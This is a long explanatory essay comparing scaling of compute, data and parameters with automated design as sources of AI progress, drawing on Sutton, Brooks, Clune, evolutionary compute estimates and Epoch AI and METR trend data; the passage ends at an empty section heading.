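# Will AI progress keep coming from larger models, or from automated design of AI systems?

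## What scaling and automated design mean

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems, including chatbots and coding agents, are large neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Developers have improved them partly by making them bigger and partly by finding better ways to build them. Until recently, people found almost all of those better ways themselves. There are now two competing views of where further improvement will come from. The first is scaling, in which developers keep the basic design but use a larger network, more data and more computing hardware. The second is automated design, in which a search program or an AI system proposes, tests and chooses parts of an AI system that a person would otherwise have designed. How much the two views conflict depends largely on how each is interpreted.

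### Parameters, training and compute

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results and outputs a number based on the sum. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A new network's parameters are more or less random, so its output is nonsense. Training feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the first task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network develops intermediate concepts during training, without anyone programming them in. The *International AI Safety Report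 2026* (2026), an international survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image network whose early layers learn to detect edges and whose later layers combine them into faces.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model, although people also use "compute" loosely for the chips themselves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a network with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹¹), or 1.2 × 10²², operations. Doubling both the network and the data quadruples the compute, which is why parameters, data and compute tend to grow together.

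Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of general text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then adapt it for tasks in post-training. They may train it further on a narrower set of worked examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely in future. The score can reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

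The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more compute on each answer, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. This makes the term "scaling" somewhat ambiguous. A developer who spends ten times as much on reinforcement learning without adding parameters is still scaling, because they are increasing an input to the same method. Working out that this kind of reinforcement learning was worth doing, however, was design.

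### What there is to design

Even a developer who only wants a larger version of an existing model has many design choices to make. The architecture determines which units of the network connect to which and what operations each layer carries out. Most leading models use the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and has an attention mechanism that gives more weight to the relevant parts of the input. The optimiser is the rule for changing the model's parameters in response to its errors. The data mixture covers which text goes in, in what proportions, after how much filtering, and how much of it other models wrote. The training objective defines what counts as an error or a success. The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around a trained model that turn it into an agent, for instance by giving it a memory, a web browser and a loop in which to plan and act. A developer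 can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon without changing the model, whereas a new architecture usually means training again from the start.

One of these choices is how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger network and more data. Ho and colleagues calculate that a better division, published in 2022, required no new hardware and cut the compute needed to reach a given error by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time.

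### The two pictures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, writes in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that "the story is dominated by scale." It estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Much of the confidence in scaling rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its parameters, data or compute. A November 2024 TIME article on doubts about scaling traced the idea to work at the Chinese company Baidu in 2017 and at OpenAI in 2020, after which companies staked hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The confidence also rests on a historical argument by the computer scientist Rich Sutton that general methods which exploit more computation keep beating methods that rely on human knowledge.

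The view that progress comes mainly from scale still allows for new methods. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told TIME that every tenfold increase in scale requires innovations. On this view, new ideas are needed to keep scaling, but scale produces most of the progress. The same article reported fears that scaling had stopped producing gains. Models have improved a great deal since then, partly because of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The episode therefore supports neither the claim that larger pretraining runs are enough on their own nor the claim that progress had stalled.

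Automated design has an older and a newer form. In the older form, a fairly simple program searches for better designs. Neural architecture search looks through possible network structures, while evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate designs, alters the better ones and discards the worse. The researcher Jeff Clune has argued that such processes, given room to explore, will find better routes to general AI than people will by hand. The newer form uses language models to do the research, since they can read papers, write code and run experiments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop about this newer form, describes sharp disagreement over what it means that AI systems are already integral to research at the leading companies. Some people take it as a sign that fully automated research is on the way, and others as a mundane extension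 of the software tools researchers have always used.

### Degrees of automation

Part of that disagreement goes away if one asks who proposes a change, who tests it and who selects it, rather than whether the research "is automated".

| Way of working | Who proposes | Who tests | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher by hand | Person | Person | Person |
| Sweep over settings | Person lists the values | Program | Program, by lowest error |
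| Evolutionary search | Program, by altering earlier designs | Program | Program, by a score that a person chose |
| Researcher with a coding agent | Person | AI system writes and runs the experiment | Person |
| AI research agent | AI system | AI system | AI system, sometimes with a person at the end |

A sweep over settings is routine, and it already automates testing and selection. A company could therefore truthfully say that machines make most of its design decisions even if it only runs such sweeps. Proposing designs seems harder to automate. The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* saw engineering tasks as easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Evolutionary search does propose designs, but only by making alterations within a space that a person laid out. In every row of the table, a person may still have chosen the goal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*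 also treats automation as a matter of degree, and suggests tracking quantities such as how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital.

### Three readings of "automated design takes over"

The claim that automated design will take over from scaling can mean at least three things:

- (a) Most gains come from designs that a search procedure or an AI system found, and growth in parameters, data and compute contributes less.
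- (b) Developers stop raising compute, because better designs replace it.
- (c) People stop being the designers, whatever happens to compute.

Only (b) puts the two pictures in direct conflict. It was briefly popular in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained strong models with comparatively little compute and many commentators expected demand for chips to fall. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argued the opposite. A method that gets more out of each chip also makes each chip worth more, so a company may well buy more of them. Companies seem to be doing this so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, as of November 2026.

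Automated search, however, also uses compute. Each candidate design needs a trial run, which uses experimental compute, the part of a developer's computing that goes to research rather than to the final training of a released model. A developer might keep its final training runs at a constant size and use all the compute it saves for trials. Whether that counts as (b) depends on whether one counts final training compute, experimental compute, or both.

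Readings (a) and (c) are both compatible with compute that grows every year, but one can be true without the other. If AI systems did all the design work at a company while most of its gains still came from new data centres, people would no longer be the designers, but scaling would still be the main source of progress. Evidence about who does the research therefore bears most directly on (c). One example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Evidence that better methods drove past progress shows that design matters a lot, but if people found those methods, we learn little from it about whether machines can do the designing.

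*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating on its own, even with compute held fixed. The METR assessment made Davidson much more confident in the first claim but only moderately more confident in the second, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress.

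### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers usually compare gains from design with gains from scale by measuring how much less compute a better method needs. Ho and colleagues count a method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. The word "algorithmic" is a bit misleading because better training data also counts towards it, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

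Suppose a company trained last year's model with 10²⁵ FLOP. This year an automated search finds a method that gets the same result with a quarter of the compute, and the company also triples its training compute to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed to do equally well, is then 4 × 3 × 10²⁵, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a twelvefold gain. Because the two factors multiply, their shares are easiest to compare using logarithms. The new method's share is log 4 / log 12, or about 56%. Most of the gain therefore came from an automatically found design, so (a) holds narrowly, even though compute tripled and (b) was plainly false. If a person had found the method, (a) would fail with the same numbers.

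This calculation assumes that the method saves a factor of four at every size of training run, but some methods save more at larger sizes. Epoch AI points to experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Anyone who adopted the transformer and then scaled up would have recorded growing "algorithmic" gains without inventing anything more. It is not obvious how to divide the credit between scale and algorithms in such a case, so any clean split depends on a choice about how to divide it.

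### Two measures of ability

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. These debates also often use two measures of model performance. Neither shows why a model improved, so a rise in either is consistent with progress coming from larger models or from automated design.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a single score for general ability that Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken several of them, and good results on hard benchmarks raise a score most. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only when compared with each other. The index's main weakness, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises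 the more basic objection that benchmark results may show which of two models is better but not by how much. If so, equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability, and a claim that progress has sped up is harder to support.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon is calculated by estimating how long a human expert needs for each task, fitting a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success, and finding where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

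Estimates of a single model's time horizon are rough, but the trend across models is more reliable. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could still shift any single horizon by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

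The main weakness is that the tasks have mostly been self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity whose answers can be checked automatically. Most real work is less clearly defined, and deciding what to research next certainly is. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one of them models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful.

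## Arguments from the history of AI and from biological evolution

People who expect progress from larger models and people who expect it from automated design both cite the history of AI research since the 1950s, in which some kinds of method kept beating others, and biological evolution, which produced human intelligence without a designer. Because both sides can use the same precedents, it matters exactly which conclusions each one supports.

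### Sutton's argument from computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI that general methods able to use more computation overtake specialised methods that cannot. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, so far more of it becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Researchers tend to work as though the computation available to them were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program.

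Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers were trying to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much more computation. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks later replaced them, with little built in beyond convolution, an operation that applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

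Sutton draws a general pattern from these cases. Building researchers' knowledge into a system always helps in the short term, but in the long run progress levels off or the built-in knowledge gets in the way. A breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up computation through search and learning. Search means trying out many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves, and learning means improving from data or experience.

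However, Sutton's argument rests on four successes, and he does not count the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. The winning programs also differed from the losing ones in their ideas, such as self-play and convolution, which people had to invent. The record supports the claim that methods able to use more computation tend to win, which is weaker than the claim that adding computation to the current method is enough.

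Advocates of larger models and advocates of automated design can both cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", because it does not address whether extra computation should go into one larger network or into thousands of trials of smaller ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, observed that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Predicting the next token over ever more text is indeed a learning method that can use a great deal of computation. But the essay ends by recommending that researchers build in only "meta-methods", which find and capture the complexity of the world for themselves. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," Sutton writes, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. Architectures and optimisers are also human discoveries, so his argument can be extended to support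 finding them by automated search.

### Brooks's reply and Sutton's view of language models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied the following week that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. Convolution is a human design that builds into a network the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, which would otherwise take many orders of magnitude more computation to learn. People also design a specific architecture and training procedure for most problems, and they add knowledge by labeling the training data. Where they leave something out, the system can fail badly. Brooks's example is a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no human would do because stop signs are red.

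Brooks also objected to the resources that scaling requires. Progress in chips was slowing, only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, compared with 20 watts for a human brain. This objection has not held up well as a forecast about the leading companies, whose training compute has kept growing fast. His point about ingenuity has held up better. It is a problem for the view that scale alone explains past success, because so much design work went with the scale. It is less of a problem for automated design, since Brooks's examples can be treated as jobs that people still do and that an automated search might take over.

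Sutton does not regard today's language models as a clear case of the lesson. In the Patel interview, he said that they use massive computation but also build in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to overtake language models. Patel suggested starting with a language model and then training it on experience. Sutton replied that one could always start with human knowledge and add the scalable method later, but that in practice this had always turned out badly because researchers became attached to the knowledge.

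So far the compromise has worked better than that reply suggests, as recent gains from post-training methods such as reinforcement learning show. Sutton may still be right about the longer run. He grants in the essay that built-in knowledge helps at first, so a few years of good results from language models cannot settle the matter. Sutton now sounds close to Brooks on one point. He said that when networks generalise well, it is because researchers tinkered until they found a design that did, and that the field has very few automated techniques for achieving this.

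### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn as much of an AI system's design as possible. Clune calls the usual approach to general AI "manual", in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then combine them. Clune lists dozens of candidate blocks, including attention, external memory and methods for exploring, and notes that even ambitious projects had combined only about six to thirteen. Blocks interact, so one that helps in one combination may do nothing in another, and combining them all might take a large team years.

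Clune draws on some of the same history as Sutton but emphasises that learned parts replace hand-designed ones. Early vision researchers programmed whole systems by hand. Later researchers designed only the features, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, networks learned the features as well and performed better. Clune expects the same to happen to machine learning methods themselves, and points out that automated search had already found the architecture that achieved the best result at the time on ImageNet, a heavily studied image recognition benchmark.

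However, learning an architecture usually takes much more compute than learning a feature, because each candidate needs its own trial run. Clune accepts that architecture search is computationally demanding, but answers that training deep networks was too in 2010. That answer is reasonable if compute keeps getting cheaper, but it makes the case for automated design depend on the same trend as the case for scaling.

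An AI-GA would have three parts, which Clune calls pillars:

- **Learning architectures.** This is neural architecture search.
- **Learning the learning algorithm.** An outer training process improves the way an inner network learns. In one version it finds starting parameters from which the network can pick up a new task in a few steps. In another it trains a network whose internal activity does the learning, much as evolution produced brains that learn during an animal's life.
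- **Generating training environments.** An algorithm invents the tasks as well as the solutions, and presents them in a useful order.

Clune considers generating environments the hardest and least studied part. Self-play can produce an excellent Go player, but no amount of it will produce a poet, because the world of the game never changes. Scoring candidates directly on general intelligence does not work either, because early candidates would all fail, as bacteria would all fail an IQ test, and the scores would give no way to choose between them. Clune therefore favours an open-ended process that keeps inventing challenges slightly beyond the abilities of its current agents. In POET, an early system of this kind, a program alters obstacle courses for simulated walking robots and keeps a new course only if it is neither too hard for all the robots nor too easy. It also copies robots between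 courses, so that a robot can use a skill learned on one course to solve another. However, POET can only invent obstacle courses, and Clune did not know how to score an environment generator so as to reward it for producing general intelligence.

Clune thought an AI-GA was more likely than not to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain, and he expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term. The success of models designed by people is therefore not evidence against his prediction, which has no date. It does count against part of his reasoning, because developers got a long way by training one fairly uniform architecture, the transformer, on a great deal of data, without having to assemble the dozens of separate modules he expected the manual path to need.

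### What evolution is a precedent for

Clune's other reason for optimism is that automated learning of everything "is the only approach that we are certain can work", because Darwinian evolution has already produced the human mind. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that people make from this fact. The argument from problem difficulty is that if a blind process could find a design for intelligence, human engineers probably can too, by whatever method. This supports hand design or scaling as much as automated search. The more specific argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat what evolution did.

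How fast they would need to be depends on how much computation evolution involved. The best-known estimate comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, a forecast of when developers could afford to train an AI system with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. As Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes it, the hypothesis is that human architectures and optimisation algorithms will be "about as efficient as natural selection". Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation. Neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. At any moment about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive, and the average one, comparable to a nematode worm, performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second:

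10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the estimate is 10¹⁸ times larger. At the recent rate of fivefold growth in training compute a year, closing that gap would take about 26 years. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10% and treated it as a rough upper limit. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that the report's forecast, centred on the 2050s, was too late mainly because Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

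Cotra used evolution as a guide to how much compute it would take to train a model, while Clune used it as a template for searching over designs. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* draws the underlying distinction between an outer algorithm and the inner algorithm it edits, which does the acting. In evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one. In AI, the outer algorithm could be ordinary training, which adjusts parameters, or a search that changes the architecture and the learning rule. Evolution did something like both, so it does not favour either view of AI progress.

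The figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a firm upper limit either. Ahuja and Schmidt collected proposed revisions and added one of their own, which calculates how much computation the sunlight reaching Earth could power at the efficiency of the human body.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Neurons of all animals (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Energy from the Sun, at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
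| Energy from the Sun, at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| Neurons, allowing for Earth having been lucky | up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Simulation of the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |

The simulation estimate reflects Sempere's objection that Cotra counted only the brains, when evolution also needed an environment. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Sempere's post calculated that a computing budget smaller than the one for neurons would be enough to run a high-end graphics card for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface. Divided among 10²¹ worms, however, the same budget gives each only a few thousand operations per second. Whether that is enough depends on how detailed an environment has to be for intelligence to evolve in it, which nobody knows.

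### The selection effect

Allowing for luck is difficult because our own existence may not be evidence of how hard it was for evolution to find intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. If the search was very hard, a faithful rerun of evolution would usually fail, and the computation needed would include evolution on all the planets where intelligence never evolved.

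Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Suppose a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist, so heads and tails remain equally likely before you learn anything else. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. This second assumption strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no evidence.

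Without that assumption, one needs evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Observers must find that intelligence evolved once in their own ancestry, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved complex abilities separately. This suggests that evolving fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems was not exceptionally hard. It does not show how hard it was to evolve nervous systems, which happened only once, or to get from fairly clever animals to human-level intelligence.

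Timing gives some evidence about that last stretch. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. If evolution had needed many very improbable steps, most of the few planets that completed them would have done so near the end of their habitable period. With seven such steps, only 21% of those planets would have finished as early as Earth did. The same model implies at most one such step since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated 6 million years ago. It doesn't limit how improbable each step was, because on the planets that completed them all, a step with odds of one in a million takes about as long as one with odds of one in a billion.

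### Why a directed search could be cheaper

Engineers would not need to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Natural selection does not favour intelligence as such, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of it acts on other traits, such as immune defences against evolving parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. An engineer could select for reasoning alone, set increasingly difficult tests, and judge a candidate without simulating its whole life.

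Shulman and Bostrom expect large savings from this but find no basis for estimating them, and write that they could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP by these amounts leaves 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶. The highest is ten trillion times the compute used to train GPT-3, and the lowest is a ten-millionth of it. The savings are hard to estimate because they depend on how common good designs are and whether small improvements lead to them, which one can learn only by searching. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed, but they think the argument from problem difficulty holds up reasonably well despite the selection effect.

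Evolution shows that an undirected process can produce intelligence, but not that such a process is practical with the computing power available, or that it would work better than scaling up models. Clune's own programme depends on finding a shortcut that does not require "a planet-sized computer".

### Whether the historical pattern will continue

The history of AI research shows what worked under particular conditions, and people disagree about how to divide even its recent years into periods. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, counts 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 as another age of research. On that reading, the success of scaling was temporary.

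One of the conditions behind Sutton's lesson may also soon change. Hand-crafted methods lost because computation grew exponentially while the number of researchers did not. Patel asked Sutton what would happen once AI systems could do the research, since the number of researchers would then grow as fast as computation. Millions of them might usefully do the painstaking, specialised design work that people never had time for. Sutton doubted that the idea made sense, and pointed out that the game-playing program AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge. But he also called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not apply to the next 70 years.

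## Growth in compute, spending and model size, and its physical limits

Sutton's lesson from the history of AI depended on computation becoming steadily more plentiful. Compute for the largest models has recently grown much faster than chips have improved, because companies buy far more chips each year and run them for longer. This growth uses up money, electricity and manufacturing capacity, so the case for scaling depends partly on how long the growth can continue.

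### How fast the inputs are growing

The rates below come from the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's dashboard, except those for single data centres, which come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
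| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 20 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |

Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in training compute. If a company spends 3.5 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation, its compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010, which averaged 4.4-fold a year, to higher spending. If spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $150 billion in four years.

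These figures are all estimates, some firmer than others. The training figures come from a database of more than 3,700 models, described in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the frontier trend follows the models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. Training compute is easy to calculate for a well-documented model. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* gives the details for Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained for 72 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision Meta used, so the cluster could in theory have performed 10²⁶ operations. The run actually took about 4 × 10²⁵, so the chips delivered 40% of their peak speed. For a closed model, an analyst may have to guess the number of chips, the number of days and the percentage of peak speed.

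Epoch AI puts the 90% confidence interval for the fivefold trend at four to six. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend has continued, some company should by now have trained a model with nearly ten times as much compute. One may well have done so without publishing the figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that there is little data on closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold rate is well supported up to about that point and largely an extrapolation afterwards.

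Indirect evidence suggests that growth has not slowed much. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, its computing power grew roughly fourfold each year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. But both companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments, so their largest training runs may have grown at a different rate.

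Chip figures are less certain than their precision suggests because most manufacturers do not disclose exact sales, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The growth rate also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI found that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge after ChatGPT's release, when new sales grew about sixfold in a year. Growth since 2024 may have slowed further, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

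Data centres are easier to check because they are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI uses these images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The earlier dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of capacity.

### Parameters have grown more slowly than compute

Frontier models may have grown surprisingly little since 2021, although people often describe scaling as building larger models. The market research firm Omdia found that their parameter counts rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 but only about 5% a year after that, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). Over five years, growth of 5% a year compounds to 28%, while fivefold annual growth in training compute compounds to a factor of about 3,000. If both figures are right, nearly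 all the extra compute went into training on more data, including reinforcement learning, rather than into extra parameters.

Parameter counts have also become harder to interpret, because many leading models are now sparse. A dense network uses every parameter to process every token. A sparse model, also called a mixture-of-experts model, has layers with many alternative blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts in a layer and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two that it always uses, according to SemiAnalysis. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, with 104 billion active for each token.

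A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, while its active parameters determine how much computation it needs for each token. In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, N should therefore be the number of active parameters. Training Kimi K3 takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and a dense model with the same total parameter count would take 27 times as many. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3, which had 175 billion in 2020, but fewer active parameters, because GPT-3 used all of its parameters on every token.

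Kimi K3 also suggests that the plateau Omdia described may be ending. LLM Stats' *Kimi K2 0905* lists 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters for the September 2025 version of Kimi K3's predecessor, so both numbers roughly tripled in less than a year. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot AI's researchers noted that open models had stayed at around 1 trillion parameters while reinforcement learning methods improved, and they expected improving training without adding parameters to reach a limit. This is only one family of models, but its developers deliberately went back to adding parameters after relying on better training for a time.

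Developers of the leading closed models don't disclose their sizes, and estimates can be badly wrong. Before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true number. TechInsights (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters. If that is right, the largest models have roughly doubled in size each year since GPT-3, and Omdia's 5% is far too low for the frontier.

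Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell attributes the slow growth in parameters to agents, which get some of their performance from using tools rather than from a larger network. That is probably part of the reason, and another is likely the better division of compute published in 2022, which favoured smaller networks trained on more data. Slow growth in parameters does not show that scaling has stopped, because compute has grown faster than any other input.

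### Why the rates cannot all continue

If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the capacity of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. A run that took 1% of new capacity would take 2% a year later, 4% the year after, and more than 100% within seven years. So either the largest run must grow more slowly or chip production must grow faster.

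How soon this happens depends on the starting share. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 4 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, roughly 800 times as many as Grok 4's training needed. OpenAI had 10–15% of these chips, enough for about 100 times Grok 4's training compute in a year. Epoch AI has estimated that training takes about a third of AI power demand, while experiments and serving users take the rest. With that split, a company with as many chips as OpenAI could do a training run about 33 times as large as Grok 4's, so the run's share could double five times. That puts the limit at around 2030, though a company could postpone it by getting a larger share of the world's chips or cutting back on other uses.

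The leading companies have been increasing their share of AI compute, but this also has a limit. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could only grow as fast as the industry as a whole.

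The simple calculation may overstate how quickly training runs' share of the world's chips is growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computing power in use during frontier runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, nearly the same as the stock of Nvidia chips. On those figures, the share of chips a frontier run uses at any one time has hardly changed, and much of the extra compute came from using the chips for longer. But training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, which would imply that total training compute grew about 3.4-fold a year, not 5-fold. The estimates come from different samples of models, and the discrepancy is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of them.

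A slowdown in compute growth would raise the share of progress that comes from better design, even if design improved no faster than before. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and compute grows fivefold, better methods account for log 3 / log 15, or about 41%, of the growth in effective compute. If compute growth slows to the 2.5-fold growth of chip sales, that share rises to about 55%. Total progress could fall by more than this calculation suggests, because having less compute for experiments might also slow the search for better methods.

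### Longer training runs

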